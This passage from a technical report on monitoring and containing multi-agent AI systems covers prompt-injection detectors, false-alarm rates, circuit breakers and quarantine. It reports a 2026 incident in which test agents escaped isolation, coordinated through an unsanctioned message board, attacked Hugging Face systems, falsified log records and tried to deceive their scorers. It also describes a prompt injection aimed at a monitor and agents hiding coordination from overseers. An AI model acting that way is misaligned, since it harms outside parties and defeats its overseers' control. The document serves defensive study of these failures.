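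*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind, called CaMeL. It tracks the source of each value and checks the company's rules before every tool call, though the agent can complete fewer tasks as a result. CaMeL protects a single agent whose software one operator controls. When the agents belong to different companies, the supplier's agent can leave a tag off or sign a false one, so the buyer's safest policy is to tag everything from the supplier as untrusted.

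### Three kinds of detector

Tags identify risky sources, while detectors search the traffic itself for signs of harm.

A message classifier examines messages one at a time and estimates the probability that each is malicious. It may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. It could catch a review summary that tells the purchasing agent to ignore its budget, but it is likely to miss an instruction that an attacker has split across several harmless-looking messages.

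Rate-based anomaly detection compares an agent's activity with its normal level. If the search agent usually sends 40 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, an hour with 90 messages is (90 − 40)/10 = 5 standard deviations above average, which would normally justify an alert. This method needs only metadata and can detect new kinds of attack if they change the amount of traffic. It would miss a single poisoned review, which doesn't change the amount of traffic, and a genuine price cut might set off false alerts for thousands of honest purchasing agents.

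Graph methods treat agents as nodes and messages as edges, so they can consider both a message's content and its path. For example, an odd phrase that spreads from the search agent to the purchasing agent and then to several suppliers suggests a prompt infection, though the same phrase in a single message may mean little. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), most methods for detecting attacks on agent systems use graphs.

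In a small experiment reported in *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked one of six cooperating agents through a tool and compared the system's numerical state with that of a normal run. No agent's state deviated by more than 3.00 per cent, but the combined state deviated by 51.78 per cent. A detector that checked each agent separately, ignoring the connections between them, could have missed the attack.

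### G-Safeguard and SAIGuard

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced a graph detector that runs after each round of conversation:

1. **Input.** Software converts the agents' messages into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each node gets a vector for what the agent has written so far, and each edge gets one for the messages sent along it.
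2. **Computation.** A graph neural network, a model that operates on graphs, repeatedly combines each agent's vector with those of the agents that sent it messages. After *L* repetitions, the vector reflects agents up to *L* steps away.
3. **Output.** The network turns agent *i*'s final vector *h*<sub>i</sub> into a score *f*(*h*<sub>i</sub>) and then into a probability *p*<sub>i</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*(*h*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>) that the agent is compromised.
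4. **Response.** G-Safeguard removes the outgoing edges of high-risk agents, so the others no longer receive their messages in the next round.

The researchers trained the network on conversations in which they had made some agents attackers, so every example had a correct label. They then measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. In one test, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a central agent exchanged messages with the others. The share was 24.68 per cent before the agents communicated. After three rounds, it was 74.37 per cent without G-Safeguard and 29.06 per cent with it.

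G-Safeguard, a detector trained on groups of eight agents, also worked on larger groups. With 65 agents, it cut the share that had failed after three rounds from 50.77 to 11.54 per cent. But when attackers manipulated the tools of agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents failed with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes tested.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard acts only after some agents are compromised. If the purchasing agent has sent a confidential contract to an attacker, cutting its links will not undo the leak. SAIGuard is designed to avoid this by checking messages before the agents receive them.

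SAIGuard's input is the new message together with each agent's role, memory, tools and past interactions. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the recipient and then spread. Another network, trained only on harmless traffic, tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It should do this well for normal states and badly for unusual ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The threshold is:

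*τ* = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

Here *m* is the median error on harmless traffic, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from *m*. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a normal distribution. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, exceeds its threshold. It then blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it, so a false alarm does not cut an honest agent off from the group.

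Shi and colleagues compared the two systems on groups of eight agents with three attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.26 | 9.38 | 8.49 |
| Manipulated tools | 54.06 | 18.09 | 9.62 |
| False memories | 51.16 | 39.65 | 3.36 |
| Messages altered in transit | 13.99 | 2.32 | 0.00 |
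| Average | 34.62 | 17.36 | 5.37 |

Average accuracy on the agents' tasks also rose, from 63.78 per cent without a defence to 79.52 per cent with G-Safeguard and 89.83 per cent with SAIGuard. Most of SAIGuard's advantage comes from attacks that use false memories and manipulated tools. It barely improved on G-Safeguard against prompt injection, the attack in the purchase example.

The threshold may also cause more false alarms in larger groups. If errors are normally distributed, about 0.135 per cent of harmless values exceed it. A group of eight agents needs nine comparisons per message, one for each agent and one for the system, so up to 1.2 per cent of harmless messages would trigger an alert. With 80 agents, up to nearly 11 per cent would. Real errors may not follow a normal distribution, but the number of comparisons still grows with the group. However, SAIGuard kept attack success low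 in tests with 80 agents.

### Unfamiliar attacks

Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on models, network shapes and group sizes not used in its training. Later work suggests that a change of setting can be much harder to handle. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) measured the probability that a detector gives a harmful case a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Across five detection tasks, G-Safeguard averaged 47.3 per cent without retraining and 78.8 per cent after retraining on data from each setting. A language model acting as a judge scored 57.2 per cent.

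On one task, retraining raised the score from 28.7 to 92.2 per cent. G-Safeguard's method can therefore work well in a new setting, but an operator may first need labelled examples of attacks there. Such examples are scarce until attacks have happened, unless the operator stages them.

SAIGuard is trained only on harmless traffic, so every attack in its tests was new to it. But those attacks came from existing datasets and were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to make malicious messages resemble normal ones. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) points out that many graph methods assume the vectors of malicious and harmless messages remain distinguishable, and it studies what happens when this assumption fails.

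Monitoring can cover an agent's model as well as its messages. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes a detector that uses activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It tests the detector on attacks that copy the format and style of ordinary requests. The detector needs access to the model's internals, which a marketplace does not have for its members' agents and a company does not have for a model it rents from a provider.

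Graph detectors may also miss failures that involve no attacker. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of these detectors focused on malicious or manipulated agents rather than on problems such as outdated data. An agent that honestly passes on last month's prices can still cause a bad purchase, and its messages may look normal.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector that performs well in tests can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose the agents on a marketplace send 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the malicious messages and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 95 malicious messages and 9,999 harmless ones each day.

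| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 daily alerts, about 0.9 per cent, are real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 841 hours a day, full-time work for more than 100 people. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

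In general, if a share *π* of messages is malicious and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of harmless ones, the probability that an alert is real is:

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Catching more of the attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, which would reach only 1 per cent even if the detector caught all 100. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

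This is why results from small tests can mislead. In one test of SAIGuard, 98.36 per cent of its alerts were correct. If three in eight messages were malicious, as the test's three attacks among eight agents suggest, about 1 per cent of harmless messages triggered an alert. On the marketplace, where one message in 10,000 is malicious, only about 1 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

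Operators can identify attackers more reliably by counting alerts per agent. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 1,000 messages a day, and two of them each send 50 of the 100 malicious messages. An honest agent triggers about 10 alerts a day and each attacker about 57, so the attackers stand out. This fails if the attacker spreads the messages over a hundred identities. It can also flag honest agents whose work resembles an attack, such as those that test software for security flaws.

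Another option is a tripwire, such as a fake password stored where no legitimate task would need it. Harmless agents should almost never use it, so nearly every alert deserves attention. However, a tripwire catches only attackers that happen to use it.

### Reviewing alerts in stages

In staged review, a fast detector checks every message and passes its alerts to a slower, more accurate one, and people see only the alerts that remain. *A Survey on AgentOps* describes SentinelAgent, a system that begins with the whole population of agents and then inspects suspicious parts more closely.

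Suppose the marketplace adds a second model that reads each flagged message and the surrounding conversation. It confirms 90 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones, so about 86 real and 200 false alerts reach human reviewers each day. Nearly a third of the alerts they review are now real, and at five minutes each, the reviews take about 24 person-hours a day instead of 841.

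Adding the second stage lets more attacks through. The first detector alone misses five of the 100 malicious messages, and the two stages together miss between 14 and 15. The second model also has to process about 10,000 messages a day. The marketplace must either hold these messages until they are checked, which delays thousands of harmless ones, or deliver them right away and risk acting too late.

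The calculation also assumes that the second model can recognize harmless messages that the first detector wrongly flagged. If both stages rely on the same superficial signs, the second will confirm many of the false alarms. An attacker can also send harmless messages that trigger alerts until reviewers fall behind.

OpenAI's coding product, Codex, uses a form of staged review. In its auto-review mode, a second model examines only the tool calls that need elevated permissions, before they run. It can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. This reduces the number of calls to review, but harmful actions that don't need elevated permissions go unexamined.

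### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but the isolation failed, and agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents found one another by turning an internal service for installing software into a message board. The board was an unsanctioned channel, meaning a shared service that agents use to communicate although it was not provided for that purpose. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

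In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signals:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents with internet access they should not have had | The board's significance did not become apparent to the leaders who handled the July alerts |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
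| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared service under heavy agent traffic | Staff took the service offline and tightened controls, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the attack on 20 July |

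On 12 May, the agents left the first note asking others for help. By the time the 19 July alert led OpenAI to its own agents, the main attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already announced it.

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

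Both claims come from tests that OpenAI ran on its own records after the event. The company also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the results may overstate what the monitor would have caught in July. The claims cover how much the monitors would have detected, but not how many false alarms staff would have faced.

An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome, because when staff received one on 27 June, they correctly traced it to the message board but let the test continue. The monitoring had worked, and the failure was in deciding what the finding meant and who needed to know.

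OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post uses "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the report's weaker wording. Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

The incident also shows the limits of the detectors described above. A graph method that used only approved connections would have found nothing, because these agents had none. A simple rate detector on the shared service might have done better, because more than 50 agents joined the July board and sent over a thousand messages within hours of the first one. Since none of these agents should have been communicating, one confirmed message between them would have been enough for an alert. The hard part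 was recognising messages within a service that agents also used legitimately.

OpenAI could also have focused its monitoring where trouble was most likely. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

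On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test stops after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false. The rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare, since frequent false ones would either halt research repeatedly or lead staff to dismiss them quickly.

Agents can also exchange many messages in 30 minutes. The July message board averaged roughly 280 messages and files every half hour. At that rate, agents could exchange about 560 before anyone paused them if notification and assessment each took the full 30 minutes. OpenAI is developing a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond.

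Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND said in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* that the capabilities of such groups of agents already exceed our ability to monitor them. The incident is weak evidence for that claim, because OpenAI's most relevant monitors were not running. It is stronger evidence that a company can have suitable monitors and still not use them on its riskiest work.

### Privacy and encryption

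A marketplace that reads every message to detect attacks also learns what each buyer wants and the most it will pay. If the marketplace sells goods itself, it could use this information against its members. For agents that handle medical or household matters, the records may be far more sensitive.

The logs that make agents accountable can also become a form of surveillance, and others with access may use them for new purposes. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, call this a paradox of traceability. The workshop's suggestions include layered records, role-based access, and rules that delete routine data sooner than evidence of an incident. A marketplace might keep metadata for a year but delete message content after a week unless an alert has flagged it.

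Deleting content early can destroy evidence of attacks that are discovered only months later. If the marketplace kept a fingerprint of each deleted message, it could check a copy that a member later produced, but it could not recover a message that every member had also deleted.

Operators can also train a shared detector without pooling their data. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* studies a method in which each operator trains on its own data and shares only model updates. This could help small companies that see few attacks. However, the updates can still reveal something about the data, and a dishonest participant could submit updates that weaken the detector.

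Encryption creates a similar conflict. Ordinary web encryption protects a message on its way to the gateway, which can decrypt it, inspect it and encrypt it again. This makes the gateway an attractive target, because anyone who takes it over can read every message that passes through it. With end-to-end encryption, only the two agents can read the message, and the gateway can inspect only the metadata.

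Within one company, it is usually better to inspect messages inside the agents' own software, before encryption and after decryption. Companies that do not trust one another could each monitor their own side and exchange records only after an alert. They would not have to reveal their negotiations routinely, but a company whose agents were at fault might delay or refuse the exchange.

### Checking an AI monitor

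People cannot read a million messages a day, so the monitor will often be an AI model too. It shares some of the agents' weaknesses. An attacker can aim a prompt injection at the monitor, for example by adding a note that the security team has already approved the message. If the monitor and the agents run on the same model, the same injection may work on both.

The monitor also depends on accurate records. METR found small-scale falsifications by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, which made some tool calls appear to run a different command. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, and METR did not check OpenAI's claims. An operator can reduce the risk of falsified records by also recording tool calls at the gateway.

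Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the reasoning is informative. The agents in the July incident wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the software that scored them, which made those attempts easy to find afterwards. Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last, and that agents may learn to hide their coordination from monitors altogether.

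Checking a random sample of the monitor's decisions is an inefficient way to find attacks it missed. In the marketplace example, the detector missed five malicious messages among the 989,906 it did not flag, so a reviewer would find about one for every 200,000 messages read. A more practical test is to plant known attacks in the traffic and count how many the monitor catches, as long as the planted attacks resemble what real attackers would do.

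Investigators face the same problem of scale. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. It also notes that its data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. An operator that uses AI for this work should therefore have people check the original messages behind any finding that would lead it to shut down an agent or accuse another company.

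## Circuit breakers that slow or halt agent activity

OpenAI's staff understood the alert of 27 June 2026 but still let the test continue. A circuit breaker halts agent activity automatically, and people then decide whether it may resume.

Multi-agent systems may often fail to act on problems they detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of such systems. In a third of them, the fault was detected but no response removed its effects. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often detection prevents failure.

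### Breakers in software and in markets

Engineers developed the software circuit breaker to contain failures that spread from a broken service to its callers. Michael Nygard popularised it in *Release It!* (2007). Suppose a price database stops answering, and each call to it times out after 30 seconds. A gateway with 100 connections that forwards ten calls a second to it will have all 100 in use within ten seconds, and will then be unable to reach the databases that still work.

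A breaker in the gateway counts failed calls and moves between three states, called closed, open and half-open. The names come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed circuit.

| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All calls go through | Too many calls fail, and the breaker opens |
| Open | Every call fails at once, without reaching the service | A waiting period ends, and the breaker becomes half-open |
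| Half-open | A few test calls go through | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

The open state spares callers the long waits and gives the service time to recover. The half-open state tests the recovery without sending all the traffic back at once.

Stock exchanges built their circuit breakers for crashes that can happen even when every part of the market is working. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6 per cent in one day as falling prices set off more selling. American exchanges adopted timed halts the following year. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

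Individual shares also have price bands. For most of the day, the shares of large companies may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Agents can fail in either way. A broken database can stall every agent that calls it, and thousands of healthy purchasing agents can rush to buy after the same price cut. But the market pattern is harder to apply to agents. A pause helps a market because something changes during it, for example when people read the news or new buyers arrive. An agent that resumes with the same instructions and data will probably make the same choice. Whoever halts agents therefore has to change something during the pause, such as removing a poisoned review or lowering a spending limit.

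### A breaker for an agent marketplace

Suppose a marketplace normally handles 1,000 orders a minute and wants to stop runaway surges, whether caused by a prompt infection or a feedback loop between prices and orders. The numbers in this design are illustrative.

A circuit breaker first needs a signal to trigger it. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, and an unusual rate of new tools appearing in the network, but they give no numbers for these triggers. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how many buyers' agents switch sellers at the same time. The marketplace here divides the current number of orders by the usual number for that time of day.

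The time window over which a circuit breaker measures activity determines which surges it can detect. Suppose agents normally place 1,000 orders a minute, then place 2,000 extra within ten seconds. Measured over one minute, activity is three times the normal level. Measured over an hour, it rises by about 3 per cent, too little to notice.

A breaker can also measure its window in actions instead of minutes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a breaker inside a single agent that issues a warning when the same tool call, with the same inputs, appears three times among the last 20 calls. This catches both slow and fast loops but misses loops in which the inputs change slightly each time.

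A group of agents can also overshoot a limit if the software checks the signal too infrequently. *CypherMAS* (2026) describes experiments that stop a group of agents after 2,048 messages, but the software checks the total only at the start of each round. Because the agents act at the same time within a round, the final count can exceed the cap. This does little harm in the experiments because the software never delivers the messages from the last round. In a marketplace, excess orders would be harder to undo if they had already shipped.

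The marketplace can set the threshold by replaying past traffic, including its busiest sales days, and counting how often each candidate value would have caused a halt. A breaker that checks traffic every five seconds runs 17,280 checks a day, so a false trigger in one of every 10,000 checks means about 1.7 false triggers daily. That may be tolerable if each trigger causes a brief delay, but not if it causes a full halt, so the response should grow with the size of the surge.

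| Orders compared with normal | Automatic response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Random delays of up to ten seconds, and higher fees for the fastest-growing accounts | Automatically, once orders fall below twice the normal level |
| 6 times | In the affected product category, orders above $1,000 wait for the principal's approval | Staff lift it after a brief check |
| 12 times | All non-essential orders in that category stop, and the halt widens if the surge spreads | Staff classify the cause and approve a staged restart |

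The first response ends at a lower level than the one that triggered it. If both levels were the same, the delays could switch on and off every few seconds.

Mild responses can be fast enough to leave on all the time. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) proposes safeguards for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. Checking a confidence threshold adds about 38 milliseconds at each stage, and stopping to fetch new documents adds about 320 milliseconds on average. Neither delay matters much when an agent is buying servers.

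A human reviewer then needs to determine whether an attack, a fault or genuine demand caused the surge. The alert should include the signal's recent history, a sample of the orders and the principals behind them. The marketplace has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to the alert. It could let a delay expire but keep large payments on hold, because a late order usually costs less than a stolen payment.

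The marketplace restarts in stages, modelled on the half-open state of a software circuit breaker. It repairs what it can, then readmits a random 5 per cent of principals, then 25 per cent, then everyone, and stops again if the signal rises. This test is less reliable for agents than for a database, because a malicious agent can behave well until the restart is complete. Staff should therefore also confirm that they have removed the cause.

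The breaker must also keep a record of what it stopped that survives a crash. In one proposed design, software that crashes during a halt must reload its list of frozen tasks before it sends out any work. Otherwise, restarting the breaker would set the frozen agents running again.

### AgentCity's thresholds

That design comes from *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), which describes an agent economy governed through programs on a public blockchain. Unlike the DeepMind proposal, it gives specific default thresholds. Its monitor freezes an agent during a task if any of the following happens:

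- its output differs from its own recent behaviour by more than two standard deviations
- it makes more than 40 tool calls
- it exchanges more than 120 messages.

Repeated freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop of the whole mission, the set of linked tasks the agents are working on. The threshold is three freezes in one passage and more than three in another.

The software measures deviation by converting each output into a vector of 3,072 numbers and comparing it with the average vector from the agent's last 20 completed tasks. The agent freezes only if two scoring models from different companies both flag the output as unusual, so a fault in one model cannot cause a freeze by itself.

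After a freeze, human reviewers can declare a false alarm and let the agent restart the task without penalty, clarify the task's instructions before it restarts, give the task to another agent, or end the mission. If they clarify the instructions, the agent loses a little reputation. If they reassign the task or end the mission, it also loses part of its deposit.

No published test results support any of the three thresholds. Ruan and Zhang chose two standard deviations because it is a conventional rule. They say they calibrated it on 500 records from pilot missions, but they report no error rates. In the April 2026 version, the main experiments were still in progress, and the pilot studies had used five agents and simulated contracts. Human administrators can set the limits between 5 and 200 tool calls and between 10 and 500 messages, so the defaults are best treated as starting points.

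Ruan and Zhang expect a false alarm rate of about 2.28 per cent if deviations follow a normal distribution, which they have yet to confirm. If that rate applies to each check and the checks are independent, a mission with 100 checks in 20 minutes would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least three false freezes and about a 20 per cent chance of at least four. Requiring two scorers to agree should reduce these chances, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the scorers make the same mistakes.

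The thresholds also fit some tasks badly. A search agent that makes one tool call for each of 50 suppliers it compares would freeze at the 41st. New agents have no deviation score until they have completed five tasks. Because the score is based on each agent's own past, an agent whose behaviour changes gradually could shift its average and never stand out.

### Why the delay before a halt matters

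If harmful activity doubles every *T* minutes, it grows to 2<sup>t/T</sup> times its starting level before a response takes effect at *t* minutes. With a doubling time of five minutes, it reaches 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 times its starting level if the response takes 30 minutes, and 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15 times, if the response takes one minute.

The difference in total harm is even larger, because harm accumulates throughout the delay. The last column assumes that harm at each moment is proportional to activity.

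| Delay | Activity when the response takes effect | Total harm during the delay, compared with a one-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.15 times the starting level | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 2 times | 7 times |
| 15 minutes | 8 times | 47 times |
| 30 minutes | 64 times | 424 times |

If a prompt infection starts with ten agents out of 100,000, 11 or 12 carry it after a minute and about 640 after half an hour. The infection eventually runs out of new agents to reach, so a slow response may arrive when few uninfected agents are left to protect.

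A circuit breaker's delay includes the time until the next check, the time to reach a decision and the time to enforce it. With checks every five minutes, activity can double before the breaker has a new reading. AgentCity also records each freeze on a blockchain, which Ruan and Zhang estimate could take up to about six seconds, so their design stops the agent locally before recording the freeze.

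People can rarely understand an incident within a minute, so the first response has to be automatic. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated overseers may need permission to stop agents faster than any human could. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits problems that grow slowly or that an automatic response has already slowed.

Slowing activity without halting it can give human reviewers enough time to act. If random delays stretch the doubling time from five minutes to ten, activity after half an hour is eight times the starting level instead of 64 times. A mistaken delay also does much less damage than a mistaken halt, so the marketplace can trigger delays on weaker evidence.

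### How breakers performed in markets

Financial markets provide the best evidence on how circuit breakers work when many automated participants react to one another. The results have been mixed and seem to have depended heavily on the details of each design.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the value temporarily lost at roughly $1 trillion. According to the two US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a large seller had started an automated programme to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. High-frequency trading firms began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, and the futures price fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

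At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because the orders about to execute would have pushed the price down too far. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

This suggests that even a very short halt can break a loop between machines, but it is only one event, and nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause. The pause also covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments earlier, and exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators introduced the price bands for individual shares in response to the crash.

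Those bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the opening, according to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each halt followed the rules, but together they made prices harder to correct. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this safely when either was halted, and some funds fell much further than their holdings.

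In an agent marketplace, pausing one agent could cause others to be halted. Stopping a delivery agent, for example, might leave purchasing agents unable to check whether goods are available, so that they behave abnormally and trigger more halts. An operator should therefore map which agents depend on one another and, in some cases, pause a whole group together.

China's breaker, which took effect in January 2016, failed faster. It stopped share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. Both halts triggered on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. On 7 January the second halt came about two minutes after trading resumed, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

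Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt approaching rush to sell before trading stops. The regulator acknowledged that this effect had contributed. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that it can arise in a theoretical model, where a breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

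The gap between thresholds may partly explain why China's experience differed from America's. China's second threshold was two percentage points beyond the first, so traders returning from the pause had good reason to expect the market to close. The first two American thresholds are six points apart. The index triggered the 7 per cent halt on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of them.

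### Tests with AI agents

Evidence that breakers work on populations of AI agents is thin. Ruan and Zhang plan to measure how far a failure spreads through groups of 50 to 1,000 agents. They predict that the distance will grow with the square root of the group's size without governance and stay constant under the full AgentCity design, but they have no results yet. The full design also includes voting, deposits and human judges, so even if the predictions hold, the experiment would not isolate the breaker's effect.

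*From Spark to Fire* (2026) puts a breaker inside a layer that checks messages between agents. The layer splits each message into separate claims and returns rejected claims to the sender for rewriting. Since an agent could resubmit a false claim forever, the breaker ends the exchange after a fixed number of attempts. It drops the claims that still fail and forwards doubtful ones with a warning, which keeps the group working. Because the breaker acts only after the other checks have failed, results for the whole layer are weak evidence of how well the breaker itself works.

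OpenAI's two-day stop in early July is the closest thing to a field test of halting and restarting agents, although people made the decisions. The halt worked, but agents were exchanging messages again the day after testing resumed. Restarting in stages and monitoring the shared service might have revealed this before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Objections and design replies

The magnet effect could be stronger with agents than with people, since an agent can watch a signal continuously and act within milliseconds. Secret thresholds, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, make it harder for agents to rush in before a halt, but complete secrecy would also keep honest companies from planning for one. The marketplace could publish what it measures and how it responds, but choose the exact threshold at random each day, say between 10 and 14 times the normal number of orders. Processing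 orders in batches, and shuffling each batch, would also remove most of the reward for rushing.

A halt may also move activity elsewhere, much as individual shares kept falling in 2010 while futures trading was paused. If the marketplace stops orders for a popular server, purchasing agents may go straight to the supplier's website. The best response is to place breakers where actions take effect. The supplier can limit orders in its own system, and the buyer can freeze its agent's payment account, which blocks the agent's payments on every platform. Neither measure covers the whole population of agents. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure that crosses platforms, so operators must agree in advance on how to carry out a wider halt.

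Anyone who can imitate a dangerous signal can use the breaker as a weapon. A supplier might flood a rival's listings with orders during a sale, so that the marketplace halts the rival's business. Ruan and Zhang recognise this weakness in their own design, where three slightly odd interactions spread over 19 minutes could stop any mission. They propose three defences:

1. Agents with better reputations can have more freezes before an emergency stop. The limit rises from three for an agent with no reputation to six for one with the highest score.
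2. Human reviewers can remove false alarms from the count.
3. After each emergency stop, the period over which the system counts freezes doubles, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80.

The first defence makes established agents harder to target, but it also gives a compromised agent with a good record more chances to do harm. The second helps only if reviewers act before the count reaches its limit. The third appears to make the attack easier, because if three freezes within 40 minutes are enough, an attacker can space them further apart than before.

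A stronger defence is to limit what each signal can stop. Unusual activity from one principal would halt only that principal's agents, and halting the whole marketplace would require similar signals from many verified principals. To cause a marketplace-wide halt, an attacker would then need many false identities, each with a different verified owner. The marketplace could also make anyone who deliberately causes a false halt pay for it, if investigators can prove who did.

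A halt could do more harm than the surge that triggered it if, for example, it stops a hospital's purchasing agent from ordering oxygen. Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity, so the marketplace has to define essential activity before an emergency. It could register hospitals and similar buyers in advance, reserve a small amount of capacity for them and give them a telephone number for urgent orders. It should not let agents label their own orders, because an attacker would mark every order as essential. Cancellations and refunds should stay available during a halt. If a payment has left the buyer's account but the supplier has not recorded the order, the marketplace should get the order recorded or return the payment before it stops.

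The halt can also cause a second surge when it ends. If the marketplace receives 1,000 orders a minute and stops for ten minutes, 10,000 orders may be waiting. Releasing them together would overwhelm a system that can process 1,500 a minute, and the spike would probably trigger the breaker again. In general, if orders arrive at rate *λ*, the system can process them at rate *μ*, and the halt lasts *h* minutes, clearing the backlog takes:

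*hλ* / (*μ* − *λ*)

Clearing the backlog here takes 10 × 1,000 / 500 = 20 minutes, twice as long as the halt. The marketplace should therefore release waiting orders gradually, in random order, and raise the breaker's threshold slightly until the backlog clears. Each agent should also confirm its order against the current price and its principal's current limits, since either may have changed during the halt. Unconfirmed orders can expire, which shortens the queue and keeps agents from buying things their principals no longer want.

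## Quarantining compromised agents

Quarantine isolates a suspect agent and lets the others keep working, whereas a circuit breaker stops honest agents along with compromised ones. Prompt infection is the hardest threat to contain this way, because operators have to find and isolate infected agents faster than those agents infect others.

### Infection experiments from 2024

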